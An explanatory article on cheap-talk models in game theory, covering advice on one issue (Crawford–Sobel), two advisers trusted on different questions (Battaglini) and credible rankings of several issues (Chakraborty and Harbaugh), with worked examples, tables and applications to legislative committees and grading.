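# Advice on several linked decisions: multidimensional cheap talk and information spillovers

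## Advice on a single question, 1982 to 2001

Cheap talk, in game theory, is communication through messages that cost nothing to send, that the hearer cannot verify and that bind nobody. An adviser (also called the "sender" or "expert") knows facts that matter for a decision, and a decision-maker (the "receiver") hears her message and then chooses what to do. Examples include stock analysts advising investors, lobbyists advising legislators, and professors recommending their students to employers. The adviser usually wants a different choice from the one the decision-maker would make if he knew the facts, and he is aware of this. The theory is about when her message can still change his choice.

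For about two decades, economists mostly studied advice using models with one fact and one action. Real advice tends to cover several, as when a lobbyist has views on more than one bill or a professor has more than one student. An adviser whom nobody would believe on one question can be credible on several together. But she can also lose credibility on a question where she has no reason to lie, because her answer reveals something about another question where she does. Both results build on the single-question model.

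### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its most familiar version, an adviser observes a fact θ, called the state, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. She sends a message to a decision-maker, who then picks an action *a*. His payoff is −(*a* − θ)², so he would choose *a* = θ if he knew θ. Her payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², so she would always like an action higher than that by *b*. Both of them know *b*, which is called her bias.

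With squared losses, the decision-maker's best action is the average value of θ given what he has heard, and his expected loss is the remaining variance of θ. If he hears nothing, he chooses 1/2 and his expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

An equilibrium here has three parts, which Dean (2017), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, sets out. In every state the adviser sends the message that is best for her, given how the decision-maker reacts. He takes the action that is best for him, given what he believes. And his beliefs follow from her actual habits of reporting, by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The second part matters more than it may seem to, because it means that he cannot promise beforehand to act against his own judgement once he has heard her. (He could hand her the decision outright, which economists call delegation, but then he is no longer asking for advice.)

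The adviser cannot credibly report the exact state in this setting. Suppose the bias is 1/10 and the decision-maker accepts every report at face value. In state 0.4 the adviser wants an action of 0.5, so she reports 0.5. He anticipates this and subtracts 0.1, so she reports 0.6, he subtracts 0.2, and so on until, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh put it in their slides for *Comparative Cheap Talk*, communication breaks down. Using different messages would not help. If some set of messages revealed every state exactly, one of them would make him believe the state was 0.5 and act on it, and the adviser in state 0.4 would send that one. The argument works for any bias above zero, since there is always a message for a slightly higher state that she could send instead.

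Coarse reports can be credible because they leave a gap between the actions the adviser can induce. Chakraborty and Harbaugh work the same case of *b* = 0.1 with two messages, "low" for states up to 0.3 and "high" for states above it. The decision-maker chooses the average of the range reported, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". The adviser has no reason to lie in any state. Exaggerating would raise the action by half the length of the scale, which is too far to benefit her when the state is below 0.3, and above 0.3 she prefers the high action anyway. At θ = 0.2, for example, her ideal action is 0.3, which is 0.15 away from the low action and 0.35 away from the high one, so she says "low". At θ = 0.3 her ideal is 0.4, midway between the two actions, so she is indifferent. At θ = 0.5 her ideal is 0.6, which is closer to the high action, so she says "high".

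The boundary is well below the middle, so "high" covers 70% of the states and is rather vague. It has to be vague because an adviser who leans upwards would overuse a message that meant "very high", and the decision-maker would stop believing it.

The gain is still large. Inside an interval of length *L* the remaining variance is *L*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *L*. The decision-maker's expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, about 0.031, against 0.083 with no advice. The adviser gains as much, because her expected loss always equals his plus *b*², so it falls from 0.093 to 0.041. It would fall to 0.01 if she could commit to telling the whole truth, but nothing she says can convince him that she is doing so.

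### How much bias advice can stand

For a general bias *b* and two messages, she must again be indifferent at the boundary *x*, so her ideal action there, *x* + *b*, must lie midway between *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2. This gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*, which is above zero only if *b* is below 1/4.

To see why the limit is 1/4, suppose the adviser says "low" only in state 0, the most extreme case. "Low" would then lead to an action of 0, and "high" to an action of about 1/2. In state 0 the adviser's ideal action is *b*. Once *b* exceeds 1/4, that ideal is closer to 1/2 than to 0, so she says "high" even in state 0. She then says "high" in every state, and he learns nothing from it.

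Smaller biases allow more than two messages. Indifference at every boundary makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest interval has length *L*, the lengths of *N* intervals add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1 with *L* above zero. So *N* intervals fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. (Dean derives the same condition with the bias on the decision-maker's side, which makes the intervals shrink going up instead of growing.) Three intervals need a bias below 1/12 and four need one below 1/24. The condition gives these results for the most detailed equilibrium at each bias:

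| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Beyond this example, Crawford and Sobel showed that for a broad class of preferences and distributions, the adviser in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. Under further assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, judged before the adviser learns the state, and the decision-maker does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to those statements and a correct proof of the theorem, which still holds.

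The last row of the table is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them. Babbling is possible at every bias, including zero. If he ignores whatever the adviser says, she has no reason to choose her words with care, and if her words are arbitrary, he is right to ignore them. As Dean notes, nothing in the basic model rules this out. So a positive result in this literature means that informative advice can happen, while a negative result is the stronger claim that it cannot. The usual test is whether there is an influential equilibrium, in which at least two messages lead to different actions. The wording of the messages is a matter of convention, and Dean remarks that the names of football teams would do.

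Yes-or-no decisions follow the same logic. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh's slides, a professor recommends a student to an employer who will hire only if he expects ability above 3/5, on a scale where all abilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Suppose the professor wants the student hired whenever ability exceeds 0.3, and recommends accordingly. The average recommended student then has ability 0.65, so the employer follows her advice. If her standard is 0.1 instead, the average drops to 0.55 and he hires nobody. A professor who wants every student hired would praise all of them, like a seller who calls every product great, so her praise gives the employer no information.

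One obvious remedy is to ask a second expert. In *A Model Of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn on the same question. He never gains from hearing both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, he does not learn everything unless the experts can then rebut each other.

### Several issues at once

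With several issues, the state becomes a list of facts, θ = (θ₁, …, θ*ₙ*), one for each issue, and the decision-maker chooses an action *aₖ* on each issue *k*. The bias becomes a vector, **b** = (*b*₁, …, *bₙ*). In Levy and Razin's *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, the decision-maker's ideal policy is the state itself and the adviser's ideal is the state shifted by **b**. Each party may also put different weights on different issues. With squared losses, the adviser's payoff is −Σ *wₖ*(*aₖ* − θ*ₖ* − *bₖ*)², where *wₖ* is the weight she gives to issue *k*.

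If the decision-maker's payoff is a plain sum over issues and he can set each action freely, he sets every action at the expected value of its fact, regardless of his weights. The adviser's weights matter because one message can move several actions together, and her weights determine how much she will give up on one issue to gain on another.

The length of a bias vector measures how far apart the adviser and the decision maker are, and its direction is the mix of actions she pushes towards. With two equally weighted issues and a bias of 0.3 on each, both biases exceed 1/4, so he would learn nothing about either issue if she advised on them separately. But she wants both actions raised by the same amount, so they agree on the difference between the two actions. Whether she can credibly tell him about that difference depends on how the issues are linked, which can happen in two ways.

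One way decisions can be linked is through payoffs, when the best action on one issue depends on the action taken on the other. An employer with a single vacancy who hires the first candidate must turn down the second, even if their abilities are unrelated. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) deliberately leave out such links in their published article *Comparative cheap talk*. In their model, the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each issue, and the decision-maker can act on each issue independently, so any gain from adding issues must come from something else.

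Issues can also be linked through information, when facts about one are evidence about the other, even if the payoffs are entirely separate. Suppose that with probability 1/2 the second fact is identical to the first, and that otherwise it is an independent draw from the same range. The adviser with a bias of 1/10 on the first issue again says "low" or "high", with the boundary at 3/10. Her message leads to an action of 0.15 or 0.65 on the first issue, as before, but now also to an action of 0.325 or 0.575 on the second, about which she has said nothing. An information spillover is this change in beliefs about one issue caused by a message about another. If she badly wants a high action on the second issue, she is no longer indifferent at 3/10. She prefers to say "high" there and in some lower states, so the old equilibrium no longer holds.

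Spillovers can occur even when the facts are unrelated, because the form of a message can link two issues. For example, "The first project is better than the second" raises the decision-maker's estimate of one project and lowers his estimate of the other, even if the two are independent. Such a message helps the adviser on one issue and hurts her on the other, which limits how far she can exaggerate, so spillovers can support advice as well as ruin it.

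### Early signs that a second issue matters

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, kept a single fact with two possible values but had the adviser speak to two decision-makers. Suppose that when the fact takes its first value, honesty gains the adviser 3 with one audience and loses her 1 with the other, and that these figures are reversed for the second value. In private she would lie to each audience in one of the two cases, so neither can believe her. In public, honesty gains her a net 2 in both cases, so both audiences can believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. A second audience can also make an adviser less honest, which they call subversion. For example, someone writing a reference may be less honest if the person it describes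 will read it. They prove that an adviser who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public, but the reverse need not hold.

Work on policies with more than one dimension was rare in these years. Levy and Razin name a 1993 paper by David Austen-Smith as one of the few exceptions and as one origin of the idea that an adviser can speak credibly on whatever combination of issues she and the decision-maker agree about. In *Rational Debate and One-Dimensional Conflict*, Spector (2000) studied repeated public debate in a large population whose members want the same things but hold different beliefs about what each policy would do. Under specific assumptions, talk makes their disagreement either vanish or shrink to a single dimension. While they disagree along several dimensions, they can believe one another along directions at right angles to the conflict. Communication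 stops once only one dimension is left. In the working-paper version, Spector (1999) suggested that this may be related to the shape of political conflict in many countries.

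## Two advisers, each trusted on a different question, 2002

Krishna and Morgan found that a second expert is of limited use when there is a single issue, but the decision-maker can do much better with two. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two advisers who both know the facts can together reveal the state exactly, however large their biases. This "fully revealing" equilibrium exists generically, meaning for every pair of biases except those that lie along the same line. The result assumes that the facts can take any value and that neither adviser hears the other before reporting.

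### Choosing the questions

In the easiest case, each adviser is biased on a different issue. Say adviser 1 wants the first action higher than the decision-maker does but agrees with him about the second, while adviser 2 agrees with him about the first but wants the second higher. The decision-maker asks adviser 1 only about the second issue and adviser 2 only about the first, and ignores anything else they tell him. Each adviser then controls only the action on which she agrees with him, so she tells the truth.

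Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more money for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. The policymaker bases education spending on the right-wing analyst's report alone and military spending on the left-wing analyst's, and healthcare gets the rest. The left-wing analyst can then only move money between the military and healthcare, which does nothing for education. (This works as described only if spending could be negative. Their paper is mostly about what happens when options are limited.)

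Most pairs of advisers have biases that overlap more than this. Suppose adviser 1 has bias (1, 0) and adviser 2 has bias (1, 1). Both want the first action higher by 1, and adviser 2 also wants the second higher by 1. The state is (0.6, 0.5). Each adviser's loss is the squared distance between the actions and her ideal, which is (1.6, 0.5) for adviser 1 and (1.6, 1.5) for adviser 2.

The decision-maker asks adviser 1 for the sum of the two facts and adviser 2 for the first fact. If both are honest, he hears 1.1 and 0.6. He then gets exactly what he wants by setting the first action at 0.6 and the second at 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5.

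Adviser 2 does best to report truthfully on the first issue, even though she is biased on it. If she adds *d* to her report, the first action rises to 0.6 + *d*, and the second falls to 0.5 − *d* because the decision maker subtracts her report from the sum. Her loss is then (1 − *d*)² + (1 + *d*)² = 2 + 2*d*², which is smallest when *d* = 0. If she exaggerates, she loses more on the second issue than she gains on the first, and if she understates, she loses more on the first than she gains on the second.

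Adviser 1 cannot change the first action, since adviser 2's report fixes it. If adviser 1 adds *d* to the sum, only the second action changes, to 0.5 + *d*. Her loss is then 1 + *d*², which is smallest when *d* = 0, so she is honest as well.

Asking adviser 1 for the second fact, 0.5, and adviser 2 for the difference between the two facts, 0.1, is more intuitive but fails. Adviser 1 has no bias on the second issue, and adviser 2 wants both actions raised by the same amount, so she agrees with the decision-maker about the difference between them. But once adviser 1's report has fixed the second action, adviser 2's report moves only the first, which she wants to raise. If she adds *d* to the difference, her loss is (1 − *d*)² + 1, which is lowest at *d* = 1. She therefore reports a difference of 1.1, the first action becomes 1.6, and her loss falls from 2 to 1. If the decision-maker expects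 this and corrects for it, the advice unravels just as it does on a single issue.

An adviser's honesty therefore depends on how her answer changes the actions, given what the other adviser's answer has already fixed. It isn't enough that she has no bias about the quantity she reports. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), who tested the construction in the laboratory in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, also note that in Battaglini's model the equilibrium determines the dimension on which an adviser shares the decision-maker's interest, so nobody can identify it in advance from a list of issues.

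### The general proof

The same method works for any two biases that are not parallel. Let adviser 1's bias be **b** = (*b*₁, *b*₂) and adviser 2's be **c** = (*c*₁, *c*₂). Each adviser reports the state as measured along the *other* adviser's bias:

- Adviser 1 reports *c*₁θ₁ + *c*₂θ₂.
- Adviser 2 reports *b*₁θ₁ + *b*₂θ₂.

If the advisers' biases are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first adviser reports the sum of the two facts and the second reports the first fact. The decision-maker then has two equations in two unknowns, which he solves for the state.

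To see why adviser 1 is honest, suppose that adviser 2 is. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors that adviser 1's report causes in the two actions. The decision-maker always picks actions that fit adviser 2's report, so *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ = 0 whatever adviser 1 tells him. Her loss is

(*e*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*e*₂ − *b*₂)² = *e*₁² + *e*₂² − 2(*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂) + *b*₁² + *b*₂².

The term in brackets after the 2 is zero, which leaves the squared size of the errors plus the squared length of her bias. She can change only the errors, so she wants them to be zero. The argument for adviser 2 is the same with **b** and **c** swapped.

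Her bias only adds a constant to her loss, so its size is irrelevant. An adviser with bias (1000, 0) is as honest here as one with bias (1, 0). She would much prefer other actions, but no report of hers can bring them about.

An indifference curve joins all the pairs of actions that an adviser likes equally. If she weights the two issues equally, her curves are circles around her ideal point. Her direction of agreement is the tangent, at the decision-maker's ideal point, to the circle that passes through it. The other adviser's honest report confines her to this line, and she gains nothing by misreporting along it, because every other point on the line is farther from her ideal than the decision-maker's ideal point is.

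When an adviser cares more about one issue than the other, her direction of agreement is no longer at right angles to her bias. Suppose her bias is (1, 1) but she gives the first issue three times the weight of the second. If the first action rises by *d* and the second falls by 3*d*, her loss is 3(1 − *d*)² + (1 + 3*d*)² = 4 + 12*d*², so she has no reason to push for that trade. She would accept a small one-for-one trade, because she values the gain on the first issue more than she minds the equal loss on the second. This illustrates Battaglini's claim that advice depends on the local behaviour of the advisers' indifference curves at the decision-maker's ideal point, rather than on how close the ideal points are. Battaglini (1999), the working paper of the same title, proves the result in this more general form, for smooth and strictly concave payoffs, and notes that it extends to more than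 two issues.

If the biases are parallel, the two tangent lines coincide and the two reports measure the same thing, so they cannot identify a point. In theory, any other angle is enough, however small. With biases (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), for example, adviser 1 reports θ₁ + 0.01θ₂ and adviser 2 reports θ₁. The decision-maker finds θ₂ by multiplying the difference between the reports by 100. This works if both advisers are exactly right, but an error of 0.01 by either would shift his second action by one unit. "Generically" should therefore be applied with caution to advisers who can be mistaken, a problem that later authors took up.

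The decision-maker also has to know both advisers' directions of agreement to choose his questions. Battaglini points out that the advisers must know these directions too, though they need not know everything about each other's wishes. The decision-maker therefore wants each adviser to understand how the other's interests differ from her own. Babbling remains possible, as always with cheap talk, so real advisers may not reach the honest equilibrium.

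### Why neither adviser should hear the other

Each adviser's honesty depends on her taking the other's report as given. If one speaks first and the other hears her, the construction can fail. For example, with the biases (1, 0) and (1, 1) again, adviser 1 might speak first and report a sum of 2.1 instead of 1.1. Adviser 2 then knows that the two actions will add up to 2.1 whatever she reports. Since she wants both raised equally, she reports 1.1 for the first fact, and the actions become 1.1 and 1.0. Both advisers are better off than if they had been honest.

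The table compares the possible arrangements when the decision-maker takes the reports at face value and the advisers exploit this as best they can.

| Questions and timing | Actions | Decision-maker's loss | Adviser 1's loss | Adviser 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and first fact, in private | 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum and first fact, adviser 1 speaks first | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
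| Sum and first fact, adviser 2 speaks first | 1.6, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second fact and difference, in private | 1.6, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Battaglini shows that the construction still works when the advisers report publicly, one after the other, if their directions of conflict are at right angles, as with biases (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each adviser's best answer is then the same whatever the other has said, so the first to speak cannot influence the second.

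When reports are private, neither adviser would keep to an agreement made beforehand to send 2.1 and 1.1. If adviser 1 expects adviser 2 to report 1.1, she does better by reporting 1.6, which brings the second action back to her ideal of 0.5. If adviser 2 expects 1.6, she prefers to report 0.85. Each change moves the reports closer to the truth, and only honest reports are stable. Battaglini proves that this holds for all non-parallel biases with squared losses, though it can fail for other payoffs.

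### Two advisers on a single issue

On a single issue, any two biases are parallel because they lie on the same line, so the decision-maker cannot give the advisers different questions. He has to ask both for the same number and decide what to do if their answers differ.

If both advisers want a higher action than the decision maker does, he can always believe the lower of their two reports. Neither adviser gains by exaggerating alone, since the decision maker would ignore the higher report, and neither wants to understate. This equilibrium is fully revealing when the advisers report at the same time, but it is fragile because they can agree beforehand to exaggerate by the same amount, and neither would have a reason to back out. Battaglini also notes that the equilibrium breaks down if the advisers make even rare mistakes.

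If the two advisers are biased in opposite directions, Battaglini finds that full revelation is possible exactly when the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the range of possible states. On a scale from 0 to 1, biases of 0.2 and −0.2 meet this condition. But the decision-maker has to react very oddly to disagreement. Suppose the adviser who leans upwards reports 0.7 and the other reports 0.5. If the truth is 0.5, the first adviser prefers any action between 0.5 and 0.9 to the action that would follow honest reports. If the truth is 0.7, the second prefers any action between 0.3 and 0.7. To deter both lies, the decision-maker must choose an action of at most 0.3 or at least 0.9, so he has to conclude from reports of 0.5 and 0.7 that the truth is well outside that range.

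The definition of equilibrium allows this, because in equilibrium the advisers never disagree and Bayes' rule does not apply to something that never happens. Battaglini considers such beliefs implausible. He shows that if each adviser has even a small chance of observing the wrong state, there is no equilibrium in which both report the state they observe, and if the biases are large enough, there is no fully revealing equilibrium. The difficulty doesn't arise in the same way with two issues, because the advisers report different quantities and any pair of answers fits some possible state, provided that the range of states has no limits.

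Krishna and Morgan had the experts speak in turn, which rules out full revelation on a single issue. In an example from the 1999 version of their paper, two experts have biases of 1/40 and 1/9 in the same direction. In the equilibrium they describe, the decision-maker learns which of four intervals the state lies in, with boundaries at about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.34, and his expected loss is about 0.025. The less biased expert alone could also give him four intervals, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and his expected loss would then be 0.008, about a third as large.

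Experts with opposite biases can reveal the state exactly over part of its range, even if each would reveal nothing alone. But two experts with extreme biases are useless together. This is the sharpest contrast with Battaglini's result, where extreme biases do no harm unless they are parallel.

### The puzzle of biased committees

Battaglini wanted to explain something about legislatures such as the US Congress, where specialised committees study bills and report to the full chamber. According to the informational theory of legislatures, the chamber benefits because the committees know more than it does. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel published an early model of this in 1989, in which two committee members had opposite biases on one issue. They found an equilibrium in which some information was lost, but Battaglini points out that they did not prove that a fully revealing one was impossible.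 Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that members with opposite biases can achieve full efficiency under the open rule, which lets the chamber choose any policy after hearing them. Some inefficiency always remains under the closed rule, which lets the chamber only accept a proposal or keep the status quo.

One-issue models generally imply that a committee is less informative the further its preferences are from the chamber's. Krehbiel called this the outlier principle and in 1991 described it as the most robust property of such models. Battaglini, Lai, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested the 1989 model in the laboratory and found evidence for the principle, although biased members still gave useful advice.

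Real committees fit the model less well. Battaglini reports that Krehbiel found a statistically significant ideological bias in a third of congressional committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. John Londregan and James Snyder concluded in 1994 that their evidence was inconsistent with models based on committee expertise. It seems strange that a chamber wanting information would rely on committees so unlike itself.

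Battaglini argues that the distance between a committee's views and the chamber's matters much less when policy has several dimensions. Even a committee with extreme views can be fully informative if another informed party is biased in a different direction. He does not expect full revelation in practice, and he grants that his argument cannot refute the rival view that committees exist to serve particular interests. To tell the theories apart, he suggests looking at whether experts' biases point in different directions. Earlier studies had measured how far the experts' views were from the chamber's.

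In Battaglini's equilibrium, each adviser has complete control over one direction of policy, and the decision-maker loses nothing by it. Likewise, a chamber may accept every proposal from a committee because it chose the committee's jurisdiction so that the proposal the committee likes best is also the one the chamber wants. The committee's success therefore does not prove that it dominates the chamber.

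His opening example fits the theory only loosely. When the House debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of stricter rules talked about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. The two sides seem to have specialised, but if each lobby was biased mainly on its own concern, the House should, under his construction, trust the environmentalists about jobs and the car industry about health, which is roughly the opposite of what they talked about. Lobbyists may also present data that others can check, which is not cheap talk.

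The construction also needs both advisers to know all the facts, so that the decision-maker can put any question to either of them. Lobbies often know only their own field. In Kim and Rothenberg, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk and Delegation*, each lobby has its own area of expertise, and full revelation is possible only if its preferences in that area match the legislator's completely. The legislator can no longer neutralise a lobby's bias by asking it about something else.

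## One adviser who ranks the issues, 2003 to 2007

In Battaglini's model, the decision-maker uses each adviser's report to limit what the other can gain by lying. A decision-maker with only one adviser has no such check, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that he can often still trust her to rank the issues. She can rank one issue higher only by ranking another lower, so she can lie only by reversing the order.

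A comparative statement, in this literature, is a message that ranks issues against one another without giving their levels.

### Why she doesn't reverse the order

Suppose two independent facts are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser has a bias of 1 on both, four times the bias at which advice on a single issue becomes impossible. She says only which fact is higher. The higher fact is 2/3 on average and the lower is 1/3, so the decision-maker chooses an action of 2/3 on the issue she ranks higher and 1/3 on the other.

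If the facts are 0.7 and 0.4, her ideal actions are 1.7 and 1.4. With squared losses, she loses 2.21 if she gives the true order and 2.41 if she reverses it, so she prefers to be honest.

This holds for any bias *b* that is the same on both issues. Let θ₁ be the higher fact and θ₂ the lower, and let *h* and *l* be the high and low actions. The extra loss from reversing the order is

[(*l* − θ₁ − *b*)² + (*h* − θ₂ − *b*)²] − [(*h* − θ₁ − *b*)² + (*l* − θ₂ − *b*)²] = 2(*h* − *l*)(θ₁ − θ₂).

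The right-hand side is positive and doesn't contain *b*. In the example it is 2 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. The bias drops out because she wants both actions raised by the same amount, and either ranking gives her one high action and one low one. She can only choose which issue gets the high action, and she agrees with the decision-maker that it should be the issue with the higher fact.

Squared losses aren't essential. What matters is a property called supermodularity, which here means that a higher action is worth more to someone when the fact is higher. Formally, a payoff *u*(θ, *a*) is supermodular if, for any two actions *a* > *a*′, the difference *u*(θ, *a*) − *u*(θ, *a*′) never falls as θ rises. Applied to the two facts above, this gives

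*u*(θ₁, *h*) + *u*(θ₂, *l*) ≥ *u*(θ₁, *l*) + *u*(θ₂, *h*).

The left side is the adviser's payoff from reporting the true order, and the right side is her payoff from reporting the reverse. With more than two issues, any false ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order. Swapping that pair never makes her worse off, and enough swaps turn the false ranking into the true one.

The decision-maker's payoff must be supermodular too, so that he never takes a lower action on an issue because she ranked it higher. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's first theorem applies when the issues are symmetric, meaning that each party has the same payoff function on every issue and that relabelling the issues would not change the joint distribution of the facts. If both payoffs are also supermodular, the complete ranking is an equilibrium. So is every partial ranking, which sorts the issues into categories such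 as "buy" and "sell" without ordering them inside a category. The facts may be correlated and the biases may be of any size. The adviser may even want the highest possible action in every state, like a seller who always wants a higher price.

However, the adviser must not be free to choose how many issues go in each category after seeing the facts. A stock analyst with that freedom would rate everything "buy". In the single-issue model, investors can believe a "buy" rating only if the analyst would not want to push up the price of a very bad stock. In the ranking model, they can believe it because she had to rate other stocks "sell".

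In an earlier bargaining model, from *Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2003), whether one party ranks the issues honestly depends on how the other responds. Country A offers land to country B in two border regions, and only B knows how much it values each. If B can accept one offer and reject the other, A offers less land in the region that B says it values more, because B will probably accept a small offer there. B therefore has a reason to lie. If B must accept or reject both offers together, A offers more land in the region that B says it values more, so B ranks the regions honestly.

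In their example, the chance of agreement on both regions is 25% with separate offers, 61% with a joint offer and no communication, and about 70% with a joint offer and a ranking. (They print 72.4% for the last figure, but their formula gives a 70.3% chance that B accepts the offer they report, which is 0.917 in the preferred region and nothing in the other.) The 2007 model doesn't need joint offers, because the decision-maker already wants a higher action wherever the fact is higher.

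### How much a ranking conveys

In the two-issue example, each fact has a variance of 1/18 once the decision-maker knows which is higher. His expected loss per issue therefore falls from 1/12 (0.083) to 1/18 (0.056).

With *N* independent facts of this kind, the *j*th lowest is *j*/(*N* + 1) on average, and its variance is *j*(*N* + 1 − *j*)/((*N* + 1)²(*N* + 2)). Averaging the variance over all *N* places gives a loss per issue of

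1/(6(*N* + 1)).

This formula does not include the bias, but the bias determines how much the adviser can say about each issue separately. At a bias of 1/10, separate advice leaves a loss of 0.031 per issue, which is smaller than the loss from ranking two issues but larger than the loss from ranking five (1/36, or 0.028). The last column of the table gives the bias above which a complete ranking is better for the decision-maker than the best separate advice.

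| Issues ranked | Estimates, lowest to highest | Loss per issue | Ranking is better if the bias exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.042 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 | 0.028 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 1/11 to 10/11 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 1/101 to 100/101 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

At a bias of 1/10, ranking five issues would still be enough to outperform advice on a single issue, even if the adviser could report on that issue to a neutral mediator who then recommends an action. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) cites a result by Goltsman and colleagues that the best possible mediator leaves a loss of *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for biases up to 1/2. At a bias of 1/10, that loss is 0.030, slightly more than the loss from ranking five issues.

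One adviser can sometimes credibly reveal more than a ranking. In the two-issue example, she could report the exact difference *d* between the facts. Whatever *d* is, the decision-maker expects the two facts to add up to 1, so he sets the actions at (1 + *d*)/2 and (1 − *d*)/2. Misstating *d* would raise one action and lower the other by the same amount, which wouldn't help her because she wants both raised equally. The decision-maker's loss per issue then falls to 1/24, or 0.042.

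This relies on the expected sum being the same for every *d*. If low facts are more common than high ones, a large difference can lead him to raise his estimates of both facts, so she will overstate the difference. Rankings avoid this problem because, when the issues are symmetric, he expects the same sum whichever issue she ranks first.

As the number of issues grows, a complete ranking reveals nearly everything the adviser knows. Suppose a professor ranks 100 students whose abilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The student ranked 80th from the bottom has an expected ability of 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.04. In a class of 1,000, the student ranked 800th from the bottom has an expected ability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of only 0.013. In a large class, the share of students below any given level of ability is almost certain to be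 close to the probability that one student falls below it. An employer who knows that probability for each level can therefore closely estimate a student's ability from her rank.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove this in their second theorem for any distribution, provided that the facts are independent and identically distributed. As the number of issues grows, each party's average payoff per issue approaches what it would be if the decision-maker knew every fact. In the limit, the adviser falls short of her ideal payoff only because the decision-maker does not act on her bias.

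Independence is a strong condition. Suppose the value of each stock is θ*ₖ* = φ + ε*ₖ*, where φ is the state of the whole market and ε*ₖ* is particular to that stock. A change in φ moves every stock's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A complete ranking of very many stocks therefore reveals every ε*ₖ* and nothing about φ. If φ accounts for half the variance of each stock's value, the investors' loss can never fall below half of what it was without advice, however many stocks the analyst ranks. The ranking is still credible, but investors can't learn from it whether this is a good time to buy stocks at all, and an analyst who wants all prices higher is least trustworthy on that question.

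### When a vaguer ranking suits the adviser

The decision-maker always prefers the complete ranking to a partial one, since he can ignore the extra detail. With squared losses and symmetric issues, the adviser also prefers it, because her expected loss on each issue equals his plus *b*².

She may disagree if the decision is whether to hire. The employer in the earlier example hires anyone with an expected ability above 3/5, and a professor wants all her students hired. With three students, a complete ranking gives estimates of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so only the best student gets a job. If the professor names the top two without saying which is better, the employer estimates both at 5/8 and hires both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that with five students she can place three this way, at an estimate of 2/3 each, while a complete ranking would place two.

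For a very large class, she can put every student with ability above 1/5 in the top group. Their average ability is 3/5, just enough for the employer to hire them, so 80% of the class gets a job, compared with 40% under a complete ranking. If the employer's gain from each hire is the student's ability minus 3/5, a complete ranking gives him an average gain of 0.08 per student in the class, while the vague ranking gives him none because the students he hires average exactly 3/5.

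Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this might explain grade inflation at Ivy League colleges and why some elite business schools withhold grades from employers. A professor with a stronger class can make the top group larger, so Chakraborty and Harbaugh expect more inflation where students are better or improving. They offer no data on this, and the model does not determine which ranking people will use, because the complete ranking is also an equilibrium.

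An adviser who cares only about the prices her advice produces may also prefer to be vague. A finer ranking spreads the prices further apart without changing their average, so she gains from it if her reward rises more than proportionally with price and loses if it rises less than proportionally. In auctions, a seller can have a further reason to be precise. *Seller Cheap Talk in Common Value Auctions* gives conditions under which any informative ranking of the goods raises revenue, because it reduces the advantage bidders get from their private information.

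Sometimes only a partial ranking is credible. If the employer also interviews the candidates, the professor may want to rank a weak student above a strong one who will probably do well in the interview anyway. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report that with enough issues, some two-category ranking is always credible, even when the complete ranking is not.

### Favourites and unequal issues

Everything so far assumes that the issues are alike, but a professor may have a favourite student, and a salesperson may earn a higher commission on one product. An adviser with favourites can still give some useful rankings. If an employer knows that a professor favours students in her own field, he can still trust how she ranks students within that field and how she ranks those outside it, though her comparisons between the two groups are suspect.

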